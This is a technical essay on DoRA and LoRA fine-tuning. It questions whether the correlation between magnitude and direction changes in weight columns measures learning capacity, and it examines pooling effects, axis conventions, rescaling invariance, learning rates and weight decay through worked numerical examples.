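
In the table, change in length falls as change in direction rises, but the same three updates could come from full fine-tuning, LoRA or random noise. The argument is not enough to establish a negative slope for DoRA, because it applies equally to LoRA, whose correlation was +0.83.

In practice, updates differ in length. If an update stays at 45 degrees to a weight vector of length 1 while the update's length rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the change in the weight vector's length rises from 0.036 to 0.150. One minus the cosine between the old and new weight vectors also rises, from 0.0006 to 0.0076. Whether the trend between these two measures is positive or negative across a set of updates depends on whether the updates differ more in length or in angle.

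The weight changes at the checkpoints in the plots almost certainly differ in size. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) fully fine-tuned the language model BERT on language-understanding tasks and found that the distance from the pretrained weights increased with the number of training steps. The gradient argument covers only the first step. It also relies on the column moving in proportion to its gradient, but the DoRA run used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

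*Scaling Down to Scale Up* describes the argument as a theoretical demonstration that DoRA can achieve an inverse relationship. This is correct, but LoRA can achieve one as well, for instance with rank-1 updates to a single column that have equal length but different angles.

DoRA's separate parameter for length, m, makes a better case for the method. Under LoRA, a perpendicular change automatically lengthens the column, whereas DoRA's normalization cancels that lengthening. Training can also use m to produce a large parallel part without using any of the low-rank update's capacity. Wang and colleagues measured larger changes in column length under DoRA, and these also appeared from one training step to the next, as expected if training used m.

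This explains why DoRA need not show LoRA's positive trend between magnitude and direction changes. It doesn't explain a negative trend, because training could change m a lot in the same matrices whose columns turn furthest. Without an automatic link between the two changes, we would expect no fixed trend, and DoRA's weak correlation of −0.31 is compatible with that.

### What the absolute value hides

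Because Delta M ignores whether columns grow or shrink, it can even reverse the sign of a trend.

Suppose three matrices have columns of length 1, and training shrinks every column by 5% along its original direction. Training also adds a perpendicular part to each column, with length 0.1 in the first matrix, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

| Perpendicular part | New length | Signed change in length | Delta M | Delta D |
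|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.955 | −0.045 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.971 | −0.029 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.996 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.046 |

The more a column turns, the more its perpendicular part offsets the shrinkage. The signed change in length therefore rises with Delta D, just as it did without any shrinkage. But all the changes are negative, so their absolute values fall as Delta D rises, and the correlation between Delta M and Delta D is almost exactly −1.

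With the signed change, the same data would give +1. Neither number measures an ability to adjust length and direction separately, because every matrix in the example shrinks by the same fraction and then lengthens automatically according to how far its columns turn.

If all the columns had the same length, shrinking each by a little over 2% would be enough to put every layer on the falling side, at the values of Delta D in the VL-BART plots for full fine-tuning. One possible cause of such shrinkage is weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero during training. Liu and colleagues do not report signed changes in length, so whether the columns in their fully fine-tuned model shrank is unknown. Averaging the signed changes as well as the absolute ones would have answered this without any extra training.

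### How pooling layers can reverse a trend

If column lengths differ between layers, a single correlation over all layers can be negative even when the trend within every layer is positive. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

In a hypothetical example, one layer has columns of length 1 and another has columns of length 4. At checkpoints t = 1, 2 and 3, every column has changed by 0.1 × t perpendicular to its original direction and shrunk by 5% × t along it.

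| Original column length | Checkpoint t | New length | Delta M | Delta D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.0055 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.0238 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0.0570 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.801 | 0.199 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.606 | 0.394 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.413 | 0.587 | 0.0039 |

Within each layer, Delta M and Delta D rise together, with a correlation of +0.96 for the layer with short columns and +0.98 for the layer with long columns. But when all six points are pooled, the correlation is −0.46.

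The reversal occurs because column length affects the two measures differently. A 5% shrinkage removes four times as much length from a column of length 4 as from one of length 1. But the same perpendicular change turns the longer column only about a quarter as far, and Delta D depends on the square of the angle. The layer with long columns therefore has large values of Delta M and tiny values of Delta D, and this difference between the layers outweighs the trend within them.

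Without the shrinkage, and with everything else the same, the correlation over the six points becomes +0.98. So two training runs on the same pretrained layers, with the same perpendicular changes, can have pooled trends with opposite signs because the columns shrink in one run and not in the other. In this example, the signs differ even though the methods have the same capacity.

The example depends on a large difference in column length. With lengths of 1 and 2, the pooled correlation is only −0.12. The pattern can also appear without shrinkage. If the change is entirely perpendicular, with size 0.1 in a layer with columns of length 1 and 0.3 in a layer with columns of length 4, Delta M rises from 0.005 in the first layer to 0.011 in the second, while Delta D falls from 0.005 to 0.003.

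The paper does not make clear how much column lengths differed among the six VL-BART layers. *LISA* (2024) recorded weight norms while fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, and found that under LoRA the norm of the embedding layer or the output layer was often hundreds of times that of the layers between them. That comparison is too extreme to apply here, because Liu and colleagues pooled only matrices of the same type, such as query matrices, across attention layers.

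*How fine can fine-tuning be?* reports that when BERT was fully fine-tuned, deeper blocks moved further from their pretrained weights than shallower blocks did, as measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the entries, but turned less. This would be expected if the deeper blocks had larger weights. The distance measure differs from Delta M because it also counts perpendicular movement, but the results show that layers in a fully fine-tuned network can differ in opposite ways on a measure of distance and a measure of angle.

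Pooling alone cannot explain the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because both start from the same pretrained matrices and therefore the same column lengths. Their updates must also differ, either in how their size varies across layers or in their components parallel to the pretrained columns.

Computing the correlation across layers at each checkpoint, and across checkpoints within each layer, would show how much pooling contributes. Liu and colleagues had the data for both, and their plots mark layers and training steps with different colours and symbols. They describe LoRA's positive trend as consistent across all the intermediate steps, which suggests that it was present among the layers at a single checkpoint. For full fine-tuning, they describe a more varied pattern with a relatively negative slope, so the negative sign is more likely than the positive one to depend on pooling.

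### Why checkpoints do not count as separate evidence

A later checkpoint of a run includes the changes already present in earlier ones, plus whatever training added or undid in between. If the columns keep moving away from their starting point, Delta M and Delta D will usually both rise over time, and any two quantities that do so are positively correlated. In the pooling example, the correlations of +0.96 and +0.98 within layers come entirely from this shared rise.

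*Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found signs of such steady movement in LoRA. It used t-SNE to project adapter weights from successive checkpoints of six fine-tuned models onto a plane, and the checkpoints from each run lay along a smooth, nearly straight path. t-SNE can distort distances, so the paths may not be straight in the full space of weights. But if they are close to straight, a fourth checkpoint adds little information beyond how far the run has gone.

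The 24 points for each method in the VL-BART plots may then contain little more information than six, one for each layer. For six independent points, the usual approximate 95% intervals would be much wider than for 24:

| Method | Reported correlation | Interval for 24 points | Interval for 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.62 | −0.82 to −0.29 | −0.95 to +0.39 |
| LoRA | +0.83 | +0.64 to +0.92 | +0.06 to +0.98 |
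| DoRA | −0.31 | −0.63 to +0.11 | −0.90 to +0.67 |

Six is a cautious count, and the approximation is rough for so few points. On this count, the data still favour a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, since the gap between their correlations is about 2.3 standard errors on Fisher's z scale. But they no longer establish that the trend under full fine-tuning is negative. New runs with other random seeds, or data from more layers, would narrow the intervals far more than extra checkpoints from the same runs.

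## Would another definition of magnitude give another answer?

Any vector can be split into parallel and perpendicular parts, and a weight matrix contains other vectors besides its columns. Liu and colleagues could have applied the same two formulas to the rows or to the matrix as a whole, and Wang and colleagues point out that the DoRA paper gives no reason for choosing columns. The choice matters because one update can look like a change in length by one definition and a change in direction by another. Whether lengths are measured by column, by row or over the whole matrix, a network's weights can be rescaled in ways that change those lengths without changing anything the network computes.

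### Columns, rows, the whole matrix and singular values

A column's length measures how strongly the outputs respond to one input. A row's length scales one output, so multiplying the row by 1.2 makes that output 20% larger, whatever the inputs. The Frobenius norm is the length of the vector containing all the matrix's entries, so it gives a single magnitude for the whole matrix.

Magnitude could also be defined using singular values. Any matrix amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular values are the stretching factors, and the largest is the most that W can stretch any input.

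The squared column lengths, the squared row lengths and the squared singular values each add up to the same total, the sum of the squared entries, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The rank-4 LoRA update to GPT-3 therefore raised that total by 1.1% to 1.4% under every definition. But Delta M averages absolute changes over the columns, rows or singular values, so it depends on how the total is distributed among them.

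The earlier 2 by 2 matrix, with columns (3, 4) and (0, 2), has rows (3, 0) and (4, 2). The table shows the average changes for the same two updates to the matrix's first column. For singular values, the table shows only the change in size, because they have no single counterpart to a column's direction.

| Unit | Delta M, adding (0.6, 0.8) | Delta D, adding (0.6, 0.8) | Delta M, adding (1, −1) | Delta D, adding (1, −1) |
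|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Rows | 0.664 | 0.0012 | 0.933 | 0.0039 |
| Whole matrix | 0.939 | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.0345 |
| Singular values | 0.486 | | 0.259 | |

Adding (1, −1) changes only direction when magnitude is measured by columns. When it is measured by rows, the same update has the largest Delta M of any row-wise or column-wise entry in the table, because the first row grows by 1 and the second shrinks by 0.87. Between the two updates, Delta M falls from 0.5 to 0 as Delta D rises if both are measured by columns, but both rise if measured by rows. Adding (1, −1) also leaves the length of the whole matrix unchanged but raises the smaller singular value from 1.14 to 1.55.

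Definitions of magnitude can disagree more under orthogonal fine-tuning, a family of methods outside LoRA that multiplies W0 by a trained rotation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that a rotation on the input side preserves every row length and every singular value exactly, however long training lasts. The column lengths can still change a lot. In the example, rotating the two inputs by 90 degrees swaps the column lengths 5 and 2, so the column-wise Delta M is 3 and the row-wise Delta M is 0.

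For random updates to a square matrix, rows and columns give the same baseline. With 768 entries in each, automatic lengthening starts to dominate at a relative update size of about 7%. For the whole matrix, which has 589,824 entries, it starts to dominate at about 0.26%. Above that size, a random update almost always lengthens the matrix as a whole, even when many of its columns shrink.

### The axis in the published code

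The DoRA paper's notation gives one length per input, but Liu and colleagues' released code and Hugging Face's library use one per output. The label "column-wise" is ambiguous because some authors write a layer as y = xW, where x is a row vector and each column of W belongs to an output.

Bakshi quotes a comment in Hugging Face's norm function that calls the norm column-wise, even though the function returns one value per output. The source code of torchtune, a fine-tuning library built on PyTorch, also computes one norm per output.

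Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026), in *Scaling DoRA*, write the DoRA formula with row norms and survey how six major frameworks compute them. *ChainDoRA* (2026), a variant with more compressed low-rank factors, also normalizes rows, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* puts DoRA's free factors on the outputs. Most people who train DoRA with standard software are therefore learning gains on outputs.

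The formulas for the published plots use columns, but the main text doesn't specify which axis the plotting code used. If that code reused the norm from the released training code, the plots show row lengths.

It is also unclear which axis Qin and colleagues measured when they repeated the analysis on GPT-2. They define their measurement by columns, but Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 stores its attention matrices with one row per input, the reverse of PyTorch's usual layout. Code written for the usual layout would measure the other axis unless someone transposed the matrices first.

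### Measurements along both axes

Wang and colleagues measured RoBERTa-base along both axes, which is the comparison needed to address these uncertainties. Their formula multiplies each input by the magnitude of its own column, so their columns do correspond to inputs.

Under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, the changes looked much the same by rows as by columns, both from one step to the next and from the start of training to the end. This is expected, since neither method has a parameter tied to one axis and the query matrices are square. With DoRA, however, the large changes in length appeared only along the columns.

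The result is reassuring about the size of the changes under LoRA and full fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about the correlations, because Wang and colleagues averaged over layers, and two axes can give the same average but rank the layers differently. Nobody appears to have published a recalculation of the original correlations (−0.62 for full fine-tuning and +0.83 for LoRA) along the other axis.

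DoRA trains magnitudes along one axis, so the choice of axis directly affects the comparison. The resemblance that Liu and colleagues reported between DoRA and full fine-tuning may depend on measuring that axis. Their plots for DoRA and LoRA look very different, which suggests that they measured the trained axis, but the plots don't show whether it was rows or columns.

How much DoRA's magnitudes change the row lengths also varies from run to run. For a rank-128 DoRA adapter on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model for images and text, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova divided each trained magnitude by the length of the corresponding row of W0 + BA. The ratios had a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.0015, so the magnitudes changed the row lengths by a fraction of a percent from what the low-rank update alone would have produced.

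Wang and colleagues built a method called BoRA on these measurements. It normalizes each row of W0 + BA and multiplies it by a trained magnitude, then does the same to each column with a separate set of magnitudes. Its length changes were large for both rows and columns. However, only the column magnitudes are the lengths in the final matrix, because the column step changes the row lengths again.

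Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B using DoRA with either one magnitude per column or one per row. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answers an average of 6.38 out of 10 with column magnitudes and 6.33 with row magnitudes. In a separate comparison, the column version scored 6.38 at rank 64 and 6.29 at rank 65, so a gap of 0.05 is well within the variation between nearly identical runs. The reported parameter counts confirm which axis each version used. Calculated from Llama-2-7B's published layer sizes, the trained share of all weights is 2.334% with one magnitude per input and 2.337% with one per output, matching the reported 2.33% for columns and 2.34% for rows. Their row variant is therefore the version that standard software calls DoRA.

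### One length for the whole matrix

Si, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, object to both rows and columns. A matrix is itself an element of a vector space, they argue, and it is unclear why its direction should be a collection of separate column directions. They flatten the matrix into one vector, which has a single length and a single direction in the ordinary sense. When they combine this with LoRA, the fine-tuned matrix is

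W = a W0/||W0|| + b BA/||BA||

where the norms are now Frobenius norms and a and b are trained numbers. The method adds two parameters per matrix, whereas DoRA adds one per column or row.

The whole-matrix length has the mathematical advantage that, like the singular values, it stays the same when the coordinates of the inputs or outputs are rotated. Rotating the inputs changes the column lengths, and rotating the outputs changes the row lengths. But flattening the matrix removes the distinction between inputs and outputs, so the single length doesn't show which of them gained strength. This definition is more uniform, but I hesitate to call it more fundamental.

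The two trained numbers, a and b, are the lengths of the fine-tuned matrix's two summands, so they also aren't quite its magnitude and direction. If BA is perpendicular to W0 in the flattened space, the fine-tuned matrix has length √(a² + b²) and is turned away from W0 by an angle whose tangent is b/a. Raising b then turns the matrix and lengthens it, as a perpendicular update does under LoRA. Here a and b correspond to L + p and q in the earlier right-angled triangle, with L now the length of the whole matrix.

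Si and colleagues tested their method on the commonsense benchmark that Liu and colleagues used. On LLaMA-7B at rank 32, the average accuracy was 78.8% for their method, 78.4% for DoRA and 74.7% for LoRA. With about as many parameters as rank-4 LoRA, the averages were 75.9%, 61.9% and 39.5% respectively. They took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap. Still, their method has no separate column magnitudes and matched or beat DoRA in these comparisons, which makes it harder to argue that columns are the natural unit.

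### Changing the weights without changing the network

Each definition so far compares two matrices directly. But different weights can give the same outputs in a transformer, the type of network behind all the models here. Attention compares positions by multiplying a query vector and a key vector entry by entry and adding up the products. If the query matrix and any query bias terms (constants that the layer adds to its outputs) are tripled, and the key matrix and any key bias terms are divided by three, this sum stays the same.

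The same kind of exchange exists elsewhere in the network, and often for each channel, meaning each position in a vector, separately.

| Where | Function-preserving rescaling | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Multiply row i of the query matrix by c and divide row i of the key matrix by c | Biases scale too, and no normalization acts on queries or keys before the comparison |
| Value and output | Multiply row i of the value matrix by c and divide column i of the output matrix by c | The value bias scales too |
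| Normalization layer and next matrices | Multiply gain i by c and divide column i of every matrix that reads the result by c | The layer's bias scales too, and nothing else reads the result |

Some architectures add restrictions. Rotary position embeddings, which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of query and key channels, require the same factor for both channels of a pair. Query heads that share a key head must also share its factors. In models that normalize each query vector, multiplying all the query rows of a head by the same positive factor has practically no effect, even if the keys don't change.

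The exchange with a normalization layer works in GPT-2 and LLaMA, where the normalized vector goes only into the next matrices, but not in BART or RoBERTa, where that vector also continues along the residual connection, the path that carries information around a layer. BART does allow the exchange between queries and keys, which is enough to undermine the correlation that Liu and colleagues reported for query matrices.

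None of these operations changes the rank of a LoRA update. If the fine-tuned query matrix is W0 + BA, multiplying it by 3 gives 3W0 + (3B)A, which is the rescaled pretrained matrix plus an update of the same rank. Each rescaled network, pretrained or fine-tuned, computes the same function as its original.

### Reversing a correlation

In a hypothetical example, two fine-tuning methods turn the query columns of three layers by the same amounts, with Delta D equal to 1, 2 and 3 in arbitrary units. Method A changes the column lengths most in the layer whose columns turn most, while method B does the opposite.

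In the pretrained model and both fine-tuned models, we now multiply the query matrices of the three layers by 3, 1 and 1/3, and divide the key matrices by the same factors.

| Layer | Delta D | Delta M, method A | Delta M, method B | Query factor | A after rescaling | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
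| Correlation with Delta D | | +1 | −1 | | −1 | −0.94 |

All three models give exactly the same outputs as before. Delta D also stays the same, because multiplying a whole matrix by a positive number doesn't change the direction of its columns. But the correlation for method A goes from +1 to −1. By the DoRA paper's reasoning, this would mean that method A's learning capacity had gone from limited to superior.

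The contrast between the methods also disappears, even though both started from the same pretrained model. The signs were opposite before the rescaling and are both negative after it. But the ratios between the two methods' length changes in each layer stay at 3, 1 and 1/3, because the rescaling factor cancels.

The factors need not be this large. For method A, query factors of √3, 1 and 1/√3 bring the correlation to zero, and any wider spread of this kind makes it negative. With one checkpoint per layer, suitable factors can produce any correlation between −1 and +1 if at least three layers have different values of Delta D. In the VL-BART plots, the four checkpoints of a layer would share one factor. This limits the correlations that the factors can produce, but the correlation still depends on them.

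The example shows that what the network computes before and after fine-tuning does not determine a correlation of this kind, so the correlation cannot by itself measure what a method can learn. It does not show that the published correlations came about in the same way.

### What relative changes repair

A simple remedy is to divide each column's change in length by its original length. If a column grows from 5 to 6, the relative change is 20%, and it stays 20% if the matrix is tripled. Rescaling would then not change any of the numbers in the three-layer example.

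The remedy also simplifies the geometry. For a small update, the relative change in length is about p/L + q²/(2L²), and the contribution to Delta D is about q²/(2L²). Purely perpendicular updates therefore fall on a line with slope 1 in every layer, whatever the column lengths, and updates that fall off the line have a parallel part.

Switching to relative changes does not remove every effect of pooling. In the earlier example with column lengths of 1 and 4, it raises the pooled correlation from −0.46 to +0.13, still far below the correlations of +0.96 and +0.98 within the layers. An update of a given absolute size turns long columns less than short ones, and dividing the length change by L does not change that.

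Scaling each channel by its own factor is harder to deal with. Suppose an update turns the column (3, 4) into (4, 3), which has the same length. Tripling the first query channel and dividing the first key channel by three makes the original column (9, 4) and the new one (12, 3). The length then grows by 26%, from 9.85 to 12.37, and the column turns by 10 degrees instead of 16. Doing the same to the second channels instead gives (3, 12) and (4, 9), so the length shrinks by 20%. The network computes the same thing in all three cases, so whether the update changes the column's length, and in which direction, depends on a scaling that has no effect on the output.

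The next table shows which measurements stay the same when the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices undergo the same change. Lengths and singular values are measured relative to their original sizes, and directions are compared by the cosine between old and new.

| Measurement | One factor per matrix | A factor per output | A factor per input | Rotation of outputs | Rotation of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
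| Column lengths and directions | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Row lengths and directions | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Whole-matrix length and direction | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Singular values | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |

Queries and keys can exchange scaling factors for each output, and a weight matrix can exchange factors for each input with a normalization layer. Without rotary embeddings, one can also rotate the queries and keys of a head together, which preserves their products but rotates the outputs of both matrices. Changes like these preserve the network's function, but they can alter the row lengths, column lengths, whole-matrix length and singular values of a query matrix in GPT-2. A measure unaffected by rescaling has to take into account more than one matrix, or the network's outputs.

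### The earlier dispute over sharp minima

Researchers had a similar argument about why some trained networks do better than others on new data. Some proposed that the better networks end up in flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error, rather than in sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, objected that sharpness depends on the parametrization. They considered networks with rectified linear units, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones alone. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't change such a network's outputs, but it can make the minimum as sharp as one likes by the usual measures. A network that does well on new data can therefore be in a flat minimum or a sharp one, depending on how its weights are scaled.

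Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) replied in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that the problem comes from changing the parametrization without also transforming the metric, the rule for how far apart two nearby settings of the weights are. Sharpness depends on this metric. People usually use Euclidean distance without saying so, both before and after the change, but Euclidean distance in the new parameters is a different metric from Euclidean distance in the old ones. If the metric transforms together with the weights, suitable measures of sharpness keep the same value.

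The same reply applies to lengths and angles. After tripling a query matrix, one could measure it in units three times as large, and Delta M would return to its original value. With a separate unit for each channel, the column (9, 4) would again have length 5. This is a sound way to carry a measurement from one parametrization to another, but it requires a metric to start from. For a pretrained model with no record of any rescaling, consistency alone does not determine whether the first channel should count as much as the second. Euclidean column length in the released weights is one option, and choosing it needs its own justification.

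### The case for the weights as they are

A description of training can reasonably refer to the particular weights a model comes with, because the training algorithm acts on those weights. Nobody rescales VL-BART between layers before fine-tuning it. The scale of each matrix is also not entirely accidental. For instance, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favours query and key matrices of equal size over a very large one paired with a very small one.

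Training can also have different effects on networks that compute the same function. Adam takes steps of roughly the same absolute size whatever the scale of the gradient. If someone tripled a query matrix before training and kept the learning rate, the steps would be about a third as large relative to the weights. Steps in similar directions would turn the columns about a third as far, and Delta D would be about a ninth of what it would have been. The fine-tuned model would also be different, so the three-layer example can't be used to predict the effect of rescaling before training.

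*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves a related result for LoRA's factors, A and B. Of the rewritings that preserve their product, Adam with shared settings respects only reorderings and sign changes of the rank channels, while plain gradient descent also respects rotations. Training therefore depends on the parametrization, and a measurement that ignored it would miss part of how training works.

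This supports using Delta M and Delta D to record how an optimizer moved a particular set of weights, but not to measure learning capacity. Learning capacity concerns what a method can reach, which rescaling does not change. Comparing two adapters layer by layer is fairly safe if they were trained on the same pretrained model, because they share every scale in it. Comparisons between adapters for different pretrained models, or between different layers of one model, are less safe because there is no common scale. The correlations in the DoRA paper compare different layers of one model.

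## How do learning rate, weight decay and training length affect the pattern?

In the VL-BART comparison, full fine-tuning probably ran at a tenth of the learning rate used for LoRA and DoRA. Learning rate, training length and weight decay all affect how far weight columns turn and whether they grow or shrink, so they could cause some of the contrast that Liu and colleagues attribute to learning capacity.

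### The settings behind the VL-BART plots

Liu and colleagues trained DoRA on the image-text tasks with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 300. For full fine-tuning, Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) list a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 500 in *Supplementary Materials for VL-ADAPTER*. If the full fine-tuning run in the plots used those settings, its learning rate was a tenth of DoRA's.

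LoRA's learning rate is less certain. Sung and colleagues searched over 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 but left LoRA out of their tables of best rates. It was most likely 0.001, because Liu and colleagues state that they took over LoRA's setup for DoRA. The video tasks also support this value. The main paper, *VL-Adapter* (2021), divides every method's rate by three for video, and DoRA's video rate is 0.0003, about a third of 0.001. But Liu and colleagues did not copy every setting, as DoRA's batch size of 300 shows. The project's public code, *VL-Adapter* (Sung, Cho and Bansal, 2022), has a script that runs LoRA with its best settings, where the rate can be confirmed.

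Training length differs too. The four training sets together hold about 2.2 million questions and captions. If one pass covers each question and caption once, 20 passes take about 88,000 steps at a batch size of 500 and 147,000 at a batch size of 300. In all these runs the learning rate rises from zero over the first tenth of training and then falls linearly, so the sum of the rates over all steps is half the peak rate times the number of steps. That sum is a rough guide to how far Adam can move each trained parameter.

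| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | probably 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Passes through the data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Approximate steps | 88,000 | 88,000 | 147,000 |
| Sum of learning rates | 4.4 | 44 | 73 |

The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA describe the runs of Sung and colleagues.

*VL-Adapter* kept the image encoder frozen for every method, so even "full fine-tuning" did not update the whole model. Besides A and B, the LoRA run trained the language model's bias terms and normalization layers, as well as the layer that passes image features to the language model. Some of what LoRA learned may therefore not appear in the query matrices.

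### Why equal learning rates are not equal treatment

Rerunning both methods at the same learning rate would not by itself make the comparison fair, because the rate applies to the entries of W in full fine-tuning and to the entries of A and B in LoRA.

Suppose Adam moves each trained number by about the learning rate, which I'll call η. Under full fine-tuning, each entry of W moves by about η. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step changes W by

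(alpha/r) × (change in B) × A

Each entry of this product is a sum of r terms, and each term is η times an entry of A. Common LoRA code draws the entries of A uniformly from −1/√k to 1/√k, so their typical size is 0.021 in a matrix with 768 columns. DoRA's VL-BART settings use a rank and alpha of 128, and the 128 terms partly cancel to leave about √128 × 0.021 × η, or 0.24η. LoRA's first step therefore changes W about a quarter as much as full fine-tuning's does at the same learning rate, and about 2.4 times as much if LoRA's rate is ten times higher.

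That factor depends on alpha and the rank as well as the learning rate. Doubling alpha doubles it, and lowering the rank to 8 while keeping alpha at 128 raises it from 0.24 to 0.94. It also changes during training, because a step in A has no effect on W while B is zero and a larger effect as B grows. After about 20 consistent steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the entries of B are as large as those of A, and a step in A or B then changes W by a similar amount.

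By the end of the VL-BART runs, the perpendicular part of the update was roughly three times as large under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, which is close to the first-step factor of 2.4. The agreement could be a coincidence, since much happens over 88,000 steps, but it shows that the learning rates alone could explain why LoRA turned the columns so much further.

A tenfold difference in learning rates is reasonable if the aim is to get good results from each method. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The search by Sung and colleagues is compatible with this, but the true ratio may have been above ten, because full fine-tuning did best at the lowest of the three rates they tried and most of the small adapters they tested did best at the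 highest.

Liu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate in experiments that measured accuracy. On the LLaMA models, they gave DoRA the same configuration as LoRA except for the learning rate, for which they chose values between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

Comparing the methods, each at its best learning rate, shows how they change weights in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of low rank because the update sizes also differ. Isolating that effect would require comparing runs whose columns have rotated by the same amount.

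### How the trend could change during one run

The update usually grows during training. It can become large enough that the automatic lengthening from its perpendicular part outweighs the effect of its parallel part, so the sign of the trend can change during a run.

In a hypothetical example, a column starts with length 1, and its total update grows without changing direction. For every unit the column moves perpendicular to its original direction, it also moves 0.15 units backwards along that direction. This ratio is hypothetical too, chosen so that the crossover falls between the Delta D values for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

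| Perpendicular part | Signed change in length | Delta M | Delta D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | +0.001 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| 0.4 | +0.022 | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | +0.090 | 0.090 | 0.165 |

The column first shrinks, then returns to its original length, then grows. Delta M therefore peaks at about 0.011 when the perpendicular part is 0.15, falls almost to zero and rises again. As Delta D increases, Delta M falls over the range plotted for full fine-tuning (0.014 to 0.022) but rises over LoRA's range (0.10 to 0.16). A single update direction can thus produce both the negative and the positive relationship that were published, depending only on how far training has gone.

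If size explains the contrast, full fine-tuning with a higher learning rate or longer training should eventually show a positive trend like LoRA's. In that case, LoRA with a low enough learning rate should also lose its steady positive trend, and may show a negative one if the parallel parts mostly point backwards. If low rank explains the contrast, the two methods' trends should keep their opposite signs even when their columns have turned equally far.

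The four checkpoints in the VL-BART plots cannot test this. Judging by the narrow Delta D axis for full fine-tuning, each layer had already reached at least about 60% of its final Delta D by the first checkpoint. The same is true of LoRA. If either run passed a crossover, it probably did so before the first checkpoint.

Evenly spaced checkpoints would also be a poor choice for a new test. With this schedule, the running sum of the learning rates reaches half its final value a third of the way through training and 93% three quarters of the way through, so the last two of four evenly spaced checkpoints would be nearly the same network. Saving checkpoints at equal increments of Delta D would be better.

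None of the groups that compared the two methods with these measures reported how the correlation changes with the learning rate.

### What weight decay does in each method

AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, is Adam with decoupled weight decay, meaning that it shrinks the trained numbers directly instead of adding a penalty to the training loss. At each step it multiplies them by

1 − ηλ

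where λ is the strength of the decay, and then takes the usual Adam step. The same λ has a different effect on the columns in each method, because the methods train different numbers.

| Method | Numbers that decay | Effect on a column if the gradient does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W | Shortens it without turning it |
| LoRA | A and B | Moves it back towards the pretrained column |
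| DoRA | A and B, and m unless exempt | Turns it back towards the pretrained direction, and shortens it if m decays |

Under LoRA, weight decay shrinks the product BA but not the frozen W0, so both Delta M and Delta D tend to fall. Under full fine-tuning, weight decay acts on the pretrained weights, so each column's update gains a component pointing opposite to that column.

In DoRA, whether weight decay applies to m depends on how the training script chooses which parameters to exempt. Scripts often exempt bias terms and normalization gains. A script that identifies these by name may still apply decay to m, while one that exempts every one-dimensional parameter will also exempt m.

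Over a whole run, weight decay alone multiplies each weight by approximately e^(−λS), where λ is the decay coefficient and S is the sum of the learning rates. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sung and colleagues list a weight decay for VL-BART. PyTorch's AdamW defaults to 0.01, although some other versions of AdamW default to zero. If λ is 0.01 and S is 4.4, decay would shrink the pretrained weights by about 4.3% during full fine-tuning.

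That shrinkage is about twice what is needed to put every layer on the falling side. The next table applies it to columns of length 1 that turn as far as those in the full fine-tuning plots, assuming that the gradient itself adds no parallel part.

| Delta D | Delta M without decay | Delta M with 4.3% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

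The trend is positive without decay and negative with an ordinary amount of it. LoRA with the same decay would keep its positive trend, because nothing shrinks W0. So an optimizer setting that is easy to overlook could produce the published contrast even if the two methods were able to learn the same things.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the gradient can counteract the shrinkage, and training will restore the columns' length if this is needed to reduce the loss. Second, decay builds up over time, so an early checkpoint has less shrinkage and less turning than a late one. Pooling the checkpoints would then raise the correlation above −1. The published correlation of −0.62 is consistent with this effect, but also with several other explanations.

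Weight decay could have a larger effect in DoRA. If m decayed at 0.01 over a run whose learning rates add up to 73, every magnitude would lose about half its value unless the gradient counteracted the decay. The gradient surely would, but the degree might differ between layers. Changes in m would then partly reflect the balance between decay and the loss, so it would be a mistake to read them as a record of what the task required. Liu and colleagues' table of settings does not mention decay or any exemption for m.

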